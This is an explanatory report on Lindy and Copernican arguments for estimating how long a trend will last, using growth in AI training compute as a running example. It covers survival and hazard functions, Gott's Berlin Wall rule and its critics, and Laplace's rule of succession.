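# Lindy and Copernican arguments for how long an observed trend will persist

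## What it means for a trend to have an age and an end

Lindy and Copernican arguments estimate how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have more time ahead of them the older they get. For example, a book that has stayed in print for a century will probably outlast last year's bestseller. The Copernican argument reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that we are probably observing a thing at an ordinary moment in its life, neither just after its start nor just before its end. People have applied such reasoning to Broadway plays, governments and the human species. It can also be applied to trends, which much forecasting assumes will continue.

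One such trend is the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, extrapolated the trend and concluded that the largest models of 2030 would probably use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of the report. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the same work, puts this at about 10^29 FLOP for a single training run, on a cluster costing over $100 billion.

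The model's arrival date depends on the growth rate. At five times a year, a thousandfold increase from September 2025 takes 4.3 years, until about the start of 2030. At two and a half times a year, it takes 7.5 years, until 2033. So the forecaster needs to know how likely a rate that has held since 2020 is to continue for about four more years.

### Dating a trend

A trend here is a quantity changing at a roughly constant percentage rate. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The age of a trend is the time since its present growth rate set in, which can be much shorter than the time the quantity has existed. The trend ends when there is a lasting change in that rate.

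A trend can end by speeding up as well as by slowing down. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for six years, reaching 64. A forecaster extends the line three more years and predicts 512. If growth drops to 50% a year right after the forecast, the quantity reaches only 216. If the quantity instead starts quadrupling every year, it reaches 4,096. The trend has ended in both cases, and the forecast misses by more after the speed-up, when it is too low by a factor of eight, than after the slowdown, when it is too high by a factor of 2.4. The speed-up counts as an end because the old line no longer predicts the quantity, though someone who hopes for fast growth may not think of it that way.

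Both kinds turn up in AI data. The amount of new AI computing capacity that chip sales add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is a slowdown, though few people would call 2.5 times a year slow. The group's capabilities index, a composite score of what models can do, went the other way. Its leading edge has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. (The index climbs by points and not by percentages, so its straight line sits on an ordinary plot, but the definition of an end carries over.)

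It is often unclear whether a trend has ended. AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023 on Epoch AI's figures, but it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. An observer in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the pause between products for the end of the trend. The definition therefore requires a *lasting* change, which nobody can identify with confidence until some time after it happens.

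A trend's starting date is just as hard to determine. Epoch AI also fits a growth rate of 4.4 times a year to the training compute of AI models in general, beginning in 2010, so the compute trend could be in its seventh year or its seventeenth. Either age is defensible, because the two fits cover different sets of models but have similar rates. Any rule that uses only a trend's age will therefore give answers that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which starting date is chosen.

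The problem is more acute for the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days when the trend was fitted only to models from 2023 onward, and 89 days when it was fitted to models from 2024 onward. At the time of that analysis, the trend was therefore about seven, three or two years old, depending on which start date is used. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of test tasks, but METR's older task set also shows a speed-up, with longer doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

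### Survival and hazard

Statisticians describe lifetimes with two functions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that something lasts longer than a time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that it ends at t, given that it has lasted until then. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) describes the hazard rate for living things as the risk that a typical individual still alive will soon die. Each function determines the other. If H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, then S(t) = exp(−H(t)), so survival falls quickly while the hazard is high and levels off when it is low.

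An invented example with three groups of 1,000 trends, all starting on the same day, shows how much the shape of the hazard matters. In the first group, the yearly chance of ending falls from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. In the second, it stays at 20%. In the third, it rises from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The table shows how many trends are still running.

| Years since the start | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
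|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 800 | 950 |
| 2 | 480 | 640 | 855 |
| 3 | 432 | 512 | 684 |
| 4 | 410 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 | 400 | 328 | 82 |

After four years the groups have the same number of survivors but different prospects. If the hazard has been falling, a trend becomes more likely to survive another year as it ages, and at four years its chance is 97.5%. If the hazard is constant, age makes no difference, and the chance is 80%, as it was on the first day. If the hazard has been rising, a trend becomes less likely to survive another year as it ages, and four in five of the remaining trends are about to end.

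Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that many insects, frogs and grasses have a falling hazard. They produce great numbers of offspring, and those that survive the early dangers are less likely to die afterwards. Radioactive atoms of a given kind have a constant hazard, and naked mole rats come close to one. In humans, the hazard rises exponentially in later life. The terms vary by field. *Gini-Type Index for Ageing/Rejuvenating Populations* (2014) divides populations into ageing and rejuvenating, with constant hazard as the boundary, while Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, writes of things that "anti-age". In its broad sense, the Lindy effect means that expected remaining life rises with age, and a steadily falling hazard is enough to produce it.

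The chance that a trend of age 7 reaches age 11 is S(11)/S(7). This is the chance that the compute trend lasts through 2030 if it began in 2020. With a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance is 67%, and a trend of any other age would have the same chance of lasting four more years.

The hazard of a trend also has two parts, the risk of a slowdown and the risk of a speed-up. A total of 0.1 could be 0.09 for a slowdown and 0.01 for a speed-up, or the reverse. At best, a forecaster can learn something about the total from the trend's age, but nothing about which change is more likely.

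A worse difficulty is that the table follows a thousand trends per column, while the forecaster has only one. A single trend still running in its seventh year could belong to any of the three columns. Most of the dispute over Lindy and Copernican reasoning concerns what a forecaster may conclude from one trend when the shape of its hazard is unknown. Ord shows that uncertainty about the size of a constant hazard can itself lead a forecaster to expect more remaining time as a trend ages, even though the trend is not becoming more durable.

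### Median and mean

"How much longer will it last?" has at least two reasonable answers. The median remaining lifetime is the time that a thing has an even chance of outlasting. The mean is the average of all possible remaining lifetimes, weighted by probability, and is usually what "life expectancy" means.

The mean and median of a trend's remaining lifetime can be far apart because it cannot go below zero but can be very long. Suppose five trends have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 85 years left. The median is 4 years and the mean is 20. If the longest-lived trend had 885 years left instead, the mean would rise to 180 but the median would still be 4. Even with a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the mean is 10 years and the median is 6.9.

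Some distributions have no finite mean. Ord discusses one from the Pareto family, in which a thing has a one-half chance of reaching double its present age, a one-quarter chance of reaching four times that age, and so on. The median remaining lifetime equals the present age. But each further doubling is half as likely and twice as long, so each adds the same amount to the average, and there is no limit to the number of doublings. Using this distribution doesn't require believing that a trend can last forever, but any average taken from it depends on lifetimes far beyond anything observed, which Ord considers a real reason for caution. A forecaster who asks whether a trend will last until a fixed date, such as 2030, can avoid the problem because the answer requires only the ratio of two survival probabilities.

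### A delicatessen and a wall

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians and other show-business people met to discuss recent successes and failures. The journalist Albert Goldman reported their talk in "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in *The New Republic* about how long a television comedian's career would last, given how much the comedian had been on the air.

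The regulars' beliefs are less clear than the fame of the phrase suggests. Goldman wrote that a comedian's life expectancy was proportional to exposure, which sounds like the modern rule, but his explanation implies the opposite. Comedians had a limited stock of material, a weekly programme used it up quickly, and those who lasted rationed themselves to occasional specials and guest appearances. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025), a history of the idea, concludes that this "conservation of resources" conflicts with the later versions, and Ord also doubts that Goldman was describing the same principle. A comedian using up a fixed stock belongs in the table's rising-hazard column.

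The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the law its present direction in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). However much work a person has produced, he wrote, it will on average continue by an equal amount again. He added a parable about a cemetery for poets who died young, where each monument carries half a book or half a column, because promise at the moment of death equals accomplishment. In *Antifragile* (2012) the essayist Nassim Taleb moved the rule from people's output to the lifetimes of things that do not perish, such as books and technologies. A book forty years in print can expect forty more, and if it survives another decade it can expect fifty. (Taleb also says that each year of survival "doubles" the additional life expectancy, which his own figures contradict.)

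Taleb's distinction between perishable and non-perishable things does not quite hold. Frogs and insects are as perishable as people, but Ord points out that they show the broad Lindy effect over much of their lives. Mandelbrot and Taleb make claims about mean remaining life, whereas the Copernican argument concerns the median, and no single distribution can keep both equal to age.

The Copernican argument dates from 1969, when J. Richard Gott, a new Harvard graduate who later became an astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall on holiday. The wall was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations and no reason to think his visit fell at a special time. So there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle two quarters of its life, when its remaining life would be between one third and three times its age.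 He told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989. In 1993 he published the reasoning, which gives the general rule that a thing of age t has probability 1/(1+Y) of lasting at least Y times t longer.

Gott's prediction is memorable but weak evidence, because the upper end of his range was nine times the lower end and he gave it an even chance of being wrong.

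### What the age leaves out

Gott wrote that statistics on people who have already died predict a person's lifetime better than the person's age alone. He meant his formula for cases like the human race, where no such records exist. A forecaster studying a trend is usually somewhere in between, without records of many similar trends but with a fair amount of knowledge about what is driving this one and what might stop it.

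The drivers of growth in training compute are well documented. Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips running in parallel, longer training runs and better chips, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. Knowing the drivers can change a forecast even if the trend's age stays the same. In a 2025 conversation between Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, Edelman argued that growth had probably already dipped below fivefold a year. Training runs could not keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for many months falls behind on algorithms and releases products late. The two estimated that if training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow between 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year.

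The November 2026 dashboard still puts growth at five times a year. That counts against Edelman's view, but less than it seems to, because a single rate fitted to all the data since 2020 changes slowly in response to a recent change in the trend. Knowledge of drivers also has a weakness, because plausible reasons why growth must slow are easy to come up with, and Epoch AI found many of those offered for AI unconvincing. For compute, the group advises taking the recent rate as a baseline and only then considering bottlenecks and speed-ups. How far to move from the baseline depends on how strong the evidence from past growth is by itself, and the Copernican argument is the boldest attempt to quantify that.

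## Gott's Copernican argument and its critics

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, derived his rule by assuming that people can observe a thing only while it lasts and that nothing makes the present moment special. If so, the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the thing's life.

Let T be the total lifetime and t the age, so that T − t remains. The fraction of the life already past is r = t/T, and by assumption r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rest is algebra:

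1. For any X between 0 and 1, the chance that r is at most X is X.
2. If r is at most X, then T is at least t/X.
3. Subtracting t, the remaining time is at least (1/X − 1) times t.
4. Call this multiplier Y, so that X = 1/(1 + Y). The remaining time is then at least Y times the age with probability 1/(1 + Y).

Setting Y to 1 gives a 50% chance that the thing lasts at least as long again as it already has, so the median remaining lifetime equals the age. A 95% interval excludes the first and last fortieths of the life. The remaining time is 1/39 of the age at r = 39/40 and 39 times the age at r = 1/40.

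Gott's paper appeared in *Nature*, which was then 123 years old, and he applied the rule to the journal. The 95% interval for its remaining life ran from 3.15 to about 4,800 years. The rule also gives *Nature* an even chance of publishing until at least 2116 and a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 492 years.

### The missing prior

Gott's derivation goes from the probability of an age given a lifetime to the probability of a lifetime given an age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that probability theory requires a prior for this step, meaning the probabilities a forecaster assigns to possible lifetimes before taking the age into account. P. Buch had made the same objection in a 1994 letter to *Nature*, which also included a calculation that supplied a prior. Gott accepted the calculation and adopted it as a second justification for his rule.

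Gott's rule also follows from Bayes' theorem if the prior density of the lifetime T is proportional to 1/T. For a given T, the age is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so the likelihood of the observed age t is 1/T for every T above t and zero for every T below it. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to 1/T² for T above t, which becomes t/T² when scaled so that the total probability is 1. Integrating this from (1 + Y)t to infinity gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that the lifetime exceeds (1 + Y)t, as in Gott's rule.

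The 1/T prior, known as the Jeffreys prior, gives the same probability to every doubling of the lifetime T, so a lifetime between one and two minutes is as likely as one between one and two centuries. Because there are infinitely many doublings, the probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1, and Buch thought this made the rule unreasonable. Caves also criticizes the rule, but he agrees with Gott on this point because the posterior adds up to 1 and forecasts use only the posterior.

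The Bayesian form also resolves a worry about consistency. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, argued that certain versions of Gott's reasoning conflict with the normal way of updating probabilities. Monton later changed his mind, at least in part, and Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), showed that the version with the 1/T prior is consistent. For example, the rule gives something that has lasted ten minutes a one-half chance of reaching 20 minutes and a one-quarter chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, its chance of reaching 40 becomes one quarter divided by one half, or one half. Applying the rule afresh at 20 minutes gives the same answer.

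### Caves's correction

An invented example illustrates a more damaging objection from Caves. Suppose two plays open in a city each year, on random dates. One runs for exactly one year and the other for exactly ten. On a typical night, about eleven plays are running, one with a one-year run and ten with ten-year runs.

Gott's rule is correct for a visitor who picks one of the eleven plays blindly, without asking when it opened. However long the play runs in total, the visitor is as likely to have come in the first half of its run as in the second.

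Now the visitor learns that the play opened three months ago. It has either nine months left or nine years and nine months, so it is certain to run at least three more months, but Gott's rule puts the chance at 50%. If the play opened nine years ago, it is certain to close within a year, but Gott's rule gives it a 90% chance of running at least one more. The rule is right about the whole pool of running plays because its errors at different ages cancel out, but it need not be right about a play whose age is known.

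Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that in general, once the forecaster knows that something has reached age t, the chance that it lasts at least another Yt is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), where S is the survival function implied by the forecaster's prior. Knowing the age rules out every lifetime shorter than t and leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. The result no longer depends on the assumption that the thing is observed at a random moment.

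Buch missed this by combining a likelihood for things in progress with a prior for all things. Short and long plays open in the city in equal numbers, but on any given night the long ones outnumber the short ones ten to one, because each runs ten times as long. In general, if w(T) is the prior for all things of a kind, the prior for those in progress at a random time is proportional to T × w(T). The likelihood of 1/T cancels the extra factor of T, leaving w(T). For the three-month-old play, Buch's method would give ten-to-one odds that it is a short one. Correcting for the ten-to-one majority of long plays brings the odds back to even, as they should be, because equal numbers of short and long plays opened three months ago.

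Gott's rule for a thing of known age therefore requires w(T) itself to be proportional to 1/T². The survival function is then proportional to 1/T, and the hazard rate is 1/t. A ten-year-old thing faces a hazard of 10% a year, which falls to 5% if it reaches twenty. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Assuming it is a strong claim about how lifetimes vary, and the idea that the present is an ordinary moment does not support that claim.

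Caves accepts the 1/T² prior only for things with "no identifiable time scales". An atom whose excited state has a mean lifetime of 20 minutes does have a time scale. If it has been in that state for 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives a 20% chance that it will stay there for another hour, but the true figure is 5%, whatever the atom's age. The rule would also give a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Gott accepts that better evidence takes precedence in both cases. But in his 1997 article he also invited readers to apply the rule to their relationships, employers and countries, although there is plenty of evidence about how long these last.

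Human institutions also have time scales, though less sharp ones. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for a century, and by Gott's rule they had an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If all 30 clubs had equal chances every season, the chance would be 3.5%. Caves did not think 3.5% was exactly right, but players, managers and owners all turn over in much less than 99 years, and any sensible prior would take that into account. The Cubs won in 2016. Caves also offered Gott a bet on the survival of some elderly dogs, which Gott declined.

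The factor of T does not arise in one kind of case, when the moment of observation must come from an interval that stretches or shrinks with the thing's lifetime, so that nobody could have looked before it began or after it ended. Bostrom states this exception in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of a 2002 book, where he also points out that he had raised both of Caves's objections in 1997. The exception does not cover Gott's most famous forecast, because a tourist could have visited Berlin before the wall went up or after it came down. It does not cover trends either, since a forecaster can examine chip prices or crop yields whether or not they are following a steady trend.

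### Two geysers

Monton and Kierland accept much of this but defend what they regard as the core of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about how long geysers spout and comes across two with signs showing when they started. One has been spouting for ten minutes and the other for years. Before reading the signs, the visitor would have made the same guess about both. Afterwards, it seems natural to expect the older one to keep spouting for longer. Nobody would be surprised if the ten-minute geyser stopped in the next few minutes, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the visitor had arrived just before the older one stopped.

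They call this change of expectation a "Gott-like shift", and think it can be reasonable even when Gott's exact numbers are not. A couple married for many years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks, but Gott's rule predicts that far too many long marriages will outlast any human lifespan. The direction of the shift depends on the prior. For people past infancy it is reversed, so the longer someone has lived, the fewer further years they can expect.

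Monton and Kierland take the prior for someone with no relevant knowledge from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose argument is about units. Suppose one forecaster measures lifetimes in minutes and another in years, and neither has any idea of the scale involved. Their states of knowledge are the same, so both should use the same prior density w. But the probability of a given range of lifetimes cannot depend on the unit, so if one unit is c times as large as the other, w(cT) × c must equal w(T). Setting T to 1 gives w(c) = w(1)/c for every c, so w(T) must be proportional to 1/T.

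The 1/T prior also answers an objection that S. Goodman made to Gott in 1994. Someone who knows nothing about a lifetime in years also knows nothing about its square or square root, but treating all values as equally likely gives a different answer for each. The 1/T prior avoids this problem because if every doubling of T is equally likely, so is every doubling of T² or √T.

The argument leaves open which lifetimes the prior is about. If it applies to all the geysers that ever spout, w(T) is 1/T. After Caves's cancellation, the posterior is also proportional to 1/T, and its total is infinite. None of its weight lies below any finite lifetime, so it gives no usable forecast. If the argument applies to the geysers spouting now, T × w(T) is 1/T, so w(T) is 1/T² and Gott's rule follows. Monton and Kierland choose the second reading but say that rationality does not require either. Caves also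 describes the second reading, so the two sides agree on the mathematics and on which prior gives Gott's rule.

Even that reading needs more than ignorance of scale. Monton and Kierland explain scale invariance by saying that a forecast for a ten-minute geyser should carry over to a ten-year one with "years" in place of "minutes". Every Pareto distribution meets that condition. With exponent alpha, the chance of lasting at least another Y times the current age is 1/(1 + Y)^alpha in any unit. The median remaining life is 0.41 times the age if alpha is 2, and three times the age if alpha is one half. To get an exponent of exactly 1, the prior must also keep the same constant in front when the unit changes. That is an odd requirement for a prior with an infinite total, because the constant doesn't affect any forecast.

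Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, says that people with different information will arrive at different distributions, and that anyone using such a prior is responsible for including all relevant information. Monton and Kierland concede that complete ignorance of scale is rare. Nobody should expect a geyser to outlast the Sun, for example, so the 1/T prior must fail at some timescale. They call Jaynes's result beautiful but not typically applicable in practice, a position close to Caves's.

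### Forecasting without data

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Gott should not have assumed that the present is a random moment in a thing's life. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), he argues that this is a factual claim like any other and needs evidence. It also has testable consequences. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. If Gott's assumption holds for such governments, one in forty repressive regimes that reach 50 years should fall within the next 1.3 years, and one in forty should last more than another 1,950 years. Sober bets that far fewer would last that long.

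The Soviet Union's collapse within the 95% interval is weak evidence for Gott's assumption. Sober compares this test to tossing a coin a hundred times and calling it fair if it lands heads between 1 and 99 times.

Sober also argues that there is no default relationship between age and remaining life. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, the chance that a genus or family goes extinct does not depend on how long it has existed. Individual animals usually have less time left as they get older. Gott's rule implies that older things have more time left, and Sober sees no reason to assume this for something unfamiliar. He writes that most biologists would respond to a lack of data by telling you to collect some.

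This is clearly the better approach where many durations are available. Quiggin (2007), an economist, makes the same point in *Survivor (also at CT)*. Researchers often have only unfinished durations, such as the current runs of plays that have not yet closed, and they look for a distribution that fits them and estimate its parameters. This can be technically difficult, but they don't need to assume a uniform distribution for each case. Quiggin allows that the Copernican argument is more defensible when the sample size is one.

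Monton and Kierland reply that Gott already lets data override his argument, and that a forecaster may need some answer before data arrive. They find nothing incoherent in Sober's refusal to answer, but say it has the strange result that he would have to be no more surprised to see an ancient geyser stop in front of him than to see one stop seconds after it started. Sober could answer that, for all he knows, most geysers last slightly longer than the ancient one has, so its stopping would not be unusual. Monton and Kierland say only that other possibilities, in which its stopping would be surprising, seem more likely to them.

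This reply rests on an intuition that may come from ordinary knowledge about why things last, which is the kind of knowledge Sober asks for. Monton and Kierland themselves discuss Gott's examples of the pyramids, which have outlasted most other ancient wonders, and of ships that have made many safe voyages. A pyramid has probably stood for so long because it is solidly built, and its solidity will continue to protect it. The intuition about the geysers might have a similar basis, since an old geyser probably has a large supply of water and heat. Monton and Kierland are formally right that the Bayesian argument doesn't need such knowledge. But if the intuition comes from knowledge of causes, it cannot also be evidence for a prior that represents having no such knowledge.

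Gott's argument therefore holds only conditionally. His numbers are correct if a forecaster's prior for lifetimes has no scale and an exponent of 1. If the prior is only roughly scale-free, older things should probably last longer, but the argument doesn't determine how much longer. Caves's claim that the Copernican principle cannot supply the prior also holds for anything that an observer could have looked at before it began or after it ended. Sober's demand for evidence is hard to reject where evidence exists, but it doesn't help someone who has to forecast today without any.

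### Two plays at once

In a 2007 blog post, *Against the Copernicans*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson tries to show that Gott's rule contradicts itself. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives A a 100/110, or 91%, chance of still running in 10 weeks, and B a 50% chance. But the rule also applies to the state of both plays running, which began when B opened 10 weeks ago and so has a 50% chance of lasting 10 more. The chance that A is still running, given that B is, equals the chance for both divided by the chance for B, which is 50% divided by 50%, or 100%. Learning that B had survived would therefore make it certain that A had too, which is absurd.

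Commenters on the post replied that the joint event cannot have the same prior as the single plays. If the plays close independently, the chance that both are running in ten weeks is 91% times 50%, or about 45%, and the contradiction disappears. Weatherson answered that this saves the rule from contradiction but makes it useless, because every event is part of some larger combination of events. If knowing about such combinations counts as special knowledge, everyone has special knowledge and nobody can ever use the rule.

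In the Bayesian form, the commenters have the stronger argument. A forecaster can assign each play a scale-free prior and calculate the combination from those priors. But Weatherson shows that the rule can't apply to every description of a situation at once, so someone has to choose which one to use. This choice affects forecasts of trends. Suppose a trend is ten years old and depends on three inputs that have each grown steadily for ten years. Suppose also that all three inputs are necessary and that they fail independently. Gott's rule gives a 67% chance of five more years if applied to the trend itself, but two thirds cubed, or 30%, if applied to each input separately. The rule provides no basis for preferring either description.

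### Wedding guests

Gott noted that his assumption fails for guests at a wedding, who cannot use the age of the marriage to predict its end because they came to see it begin. Monton and Kierland explain the problem with a tour bus. Suppose a visitor knows that all geysers spout either for an hour or for many years. If the bus brings the visitor to see an eruption start and leaves a few minutes later, the visitor learns nothing about how long the eruption will last, because the view would be the same in both cases. If the bus instead happens to pass a geyser a few minutes into its eruption, they say, the visitor has evidence for the shorter time, because an eruption that had just begun would be a rarer sight if eruptions lasted for years.

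The contrast assumes that the same number of geysers are spouting at any moment, whichever answer is true. If eruptions instead begin equally often in both cases, a passenger on a passing bus is equally likely in both to see a geyser that began erupting a few minutes ago, so the sighting is no evidence for either answer. This is Caves's cancellation again, and the passenger is in the same position as the wedding guest.

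Forecasters start paying attention to a trend only after growth has been steady for some time, so they do not observe it at a random moment in its life. Gott made a similar exception for the age of the universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang. The following calculation of the effect on his rule is original to this report. Suppose nobody notices a trend in its first four years, and every later moment of its life is equally likely to be the present. Gott's reasoning then applies only to the time since year four. For a ten-year-old trend, the median remaining life falls from ten years to six.

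### Sampling attention instead of time

Treating every moment as equally likely is a choice. Gott wrote in a 1997 article that a person is likely to live in a century with a high population, because most people are born in such centuries. This reasoning samples people rather than years, and the two methods conflict unless births are spread evenly over time. Sober notes the same conflict between Gott and the philosopher John Leslie, whose argument about human extinction treats a person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live.

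The two choices give very different forecasts. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so counting in years gives a median remaining life of another 200,000 years. Bostrom instead uses a "population clock" that advances by one unit with each birth. About 60 billion people have been born, so the median is 60 billion more births, which would take 400 years if the population were 12 billion and people lived for 80 years. An online post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), counts years of human experience instead of births. It estimates that humans have lived 1 to 2 trillion person-years so far, and that a population of 7 billion would add as many again in about 200 years.

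Time can also be measured by the attention a trend receives. The following derivation is also original, and its closest precedent is the post on person-years. Suppose that attention to a trend doubles every d years until the trend ends, and then stops. Suppose also that we pick a random unit of all the attention the trend will ever receive, such as one hour of one person's thought, instead of a random moment. The fraction of the total attention already received by then is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

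If attention doubles every d years and the trend has z years left, total attention will double z/d more times, so the fraction of it accumulated so far is 2^(−z/d), provided that several doublings have already taken place. The chance that at least z years remain is the same. It equals one half when z = d, so **the median remaining time is one doubling time of attention**, regardless of the trend's age. The hazard is constant, and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 5.3 doubling times.

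For a ten-year-old trend whose audience doubles every two years, Gott's rule gives a median of ten more years and a 71% chance of at least four. Sampling attention gives a median of about two years and a 25% chance of at least four. This second pair of figures is an approximation that fails if the trend's age, t, is short compared with the doubling time, d. The exact median is d × log₂(2 − 2^(−t/d)). For very small t this is close to t, as in Gott's rule, because attention has hardly had time to grow.

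Caves's correction applies to this version as well, so the calculation does not show that popular trends are about to end. Trends that last longer collect more attention in total, so they are over-represented among random units of attention. Allowing for this cancels the result and leaves only the prior. The calculation does show how much Gott's answer depends on his choice of clock. Let A(t) be the total count on some clock by age t, whether of years, births or hours of attention. Applying Gott's reasoning to that clock is the same as assuming a survival function proportional to 1/A(t). The choice of what to sample is therefore an implicit choice of prior.

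Gott's rule can also be applied to the level a trend has reached instead of its age. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, reaching 1,024. Applied to years, the rule gives a median of ten more years, by which time the quantity would pass a million. Applied to the level, it gives an even chance that the trend ends before the quantity reaches 2,048, which is only one year away. (This comparison is original too.) Treating the present as a random point in time looks natural on a logarithmic plot, but on an ordinary plot of the same data, where most of the rise took place in the last few years, sampling the level looks just as natural.

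The version based on level is open to at least some doubt. It gives a trend an even chance of completing each further doubling, however many it has already completed, so only about one trend in a million would complete another twenty. A count of how many trends began and how long each lasted could refute this version, but a few known examples of trends that lasted that long could not, because people remember the survivors and forget the rest.

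## How uncertainty about risk produces a Lindy effect

Gott's rule holds only if lifetimes follow one particular curve, and assuming that the present is an ordinary moment doesn't establish that they do. Ord derives nearly the same curve from a more familiar kind of uncertainty, in which a trend faces a steady risk of ending but the forecaster doesn't know how large the risk is. The longer the trend lasts, the smaller the risk probably is.

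### What alpha means

Under a Pareto distribution, something of age t has probability (t/u)^alpha of reaching a later age u. Its hazard rate is alpha/t, which falls with age whatever the value of alpha. A higher alpha means a higher hazard at every age and less time left.

The narrow Lindy effect comes in two versions that need different values of alpha. If the median remaining life is always q times the age, the chance of reaching age (1 + q)t must be one half, which gives alpha = ln 2 / ln(1 + q). For a median equal to the age, q is 1 and so is alpha. (A few odder curves also meet this condition, such as the one for things that can end only at ages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with an even chance each time. Only a Pareto distribution makes every percentile of remaining life proportional to age.)

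A Lindy effect can also be defined by the mean remaining life, m. Each year that passes reduces m by one year, but surviving that year rules out the possibility of ending in it, which raises m by h × m, where h is the hazard rate. So m changes at a rate of hm − 1 a year. If m is always p times the age t, it must grow by p a year, so h = (1 + 1/p)/t. This is the hazard rate of a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1 + 1/p. If the mean remaining life equals the age, p is 1 and alpha is 2. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) reaches the same family of distributions for the lifetimes of detectable signals from alien technology, but gives the exponent of the probability density, which is alpha + 1.

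| Alpha | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance that a 7-year-old trend lasts 4 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 × age | infinite | 80% |
| 1 | 1 × age | infinite | 64% |
| 2 | 0.41 × age | 1 × age | 40% |
| 3 | 0.26 × age | 0.5 × age | 26% |

The median remaining life equals the present age only when alpha is 1, and the mean does only when alpha is 2, so they cannot both equal it. When alpha is 1, the mean is infinite, because each doubling of the longest possible lifetime adds the same amount to the mean. If nothing could last beyond ten times its present age, the mean remaining life would be 2.3 times that age. With a cap of a thousand times the age, it would be 6.9 times.

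People who quote the Lindy effect rarely say which version they mean, though the choice changes the chance in the last column from 64% to 40%. Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, picks an alpha of 2 "as is reasonable" and concludes that a ten-year-old technology can be expected to last another ten years. He gives no data for the figure and says it matters less than the fact that expected remaining life increases with age.

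### Laplace's urn

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that a run with no interruptions so far will end at the next trial. For example, an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and the first n balls are all white. If the fraction of black balls is f, the chance of drawing n white balls in a row is (1 − f)^n. If every value of f was equally likely beforehand, the probability density of f after the draws is (n + 1)(1 − f)^n. The chance that the next ball is black is the mean of this distribution, 1/(n + 2).

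The rule also implies that, after n white balls, the chance of drawing at least m more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After ten white balls there is an even chance of at least eleven more, and after a hundred, of at least 101 more. Ord points out that this is the discrete form of the median version of the Lindy effect, including the infinite mean. Yet the urn never changes, so the chance of drawing a black ball is the same on every draw.

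Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* reports that Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day. By the same rule, the Sun has only an even chance of rising every day for the next 5,000 years. Arbital objects that we now know a good deal about the Sun from physics, and that even Laplace should perhaps have treated "the Sun always rises" as an especially likely hypothesis. Doing so would greatly change the forecast, because a forecaster who gave that hypothesis a prior probability of just 1%, and spread the rest evenly over all possible daily chances of sunrise, would be more than 99.99% sure of it after 5,000 years.

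Trends raise a further problem, because time is not divided into separate trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If each year counts as a trial, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%. The forecasts differ because they start from different priors. Before any observations, counting by decades gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while counting by years gives it 1/11.

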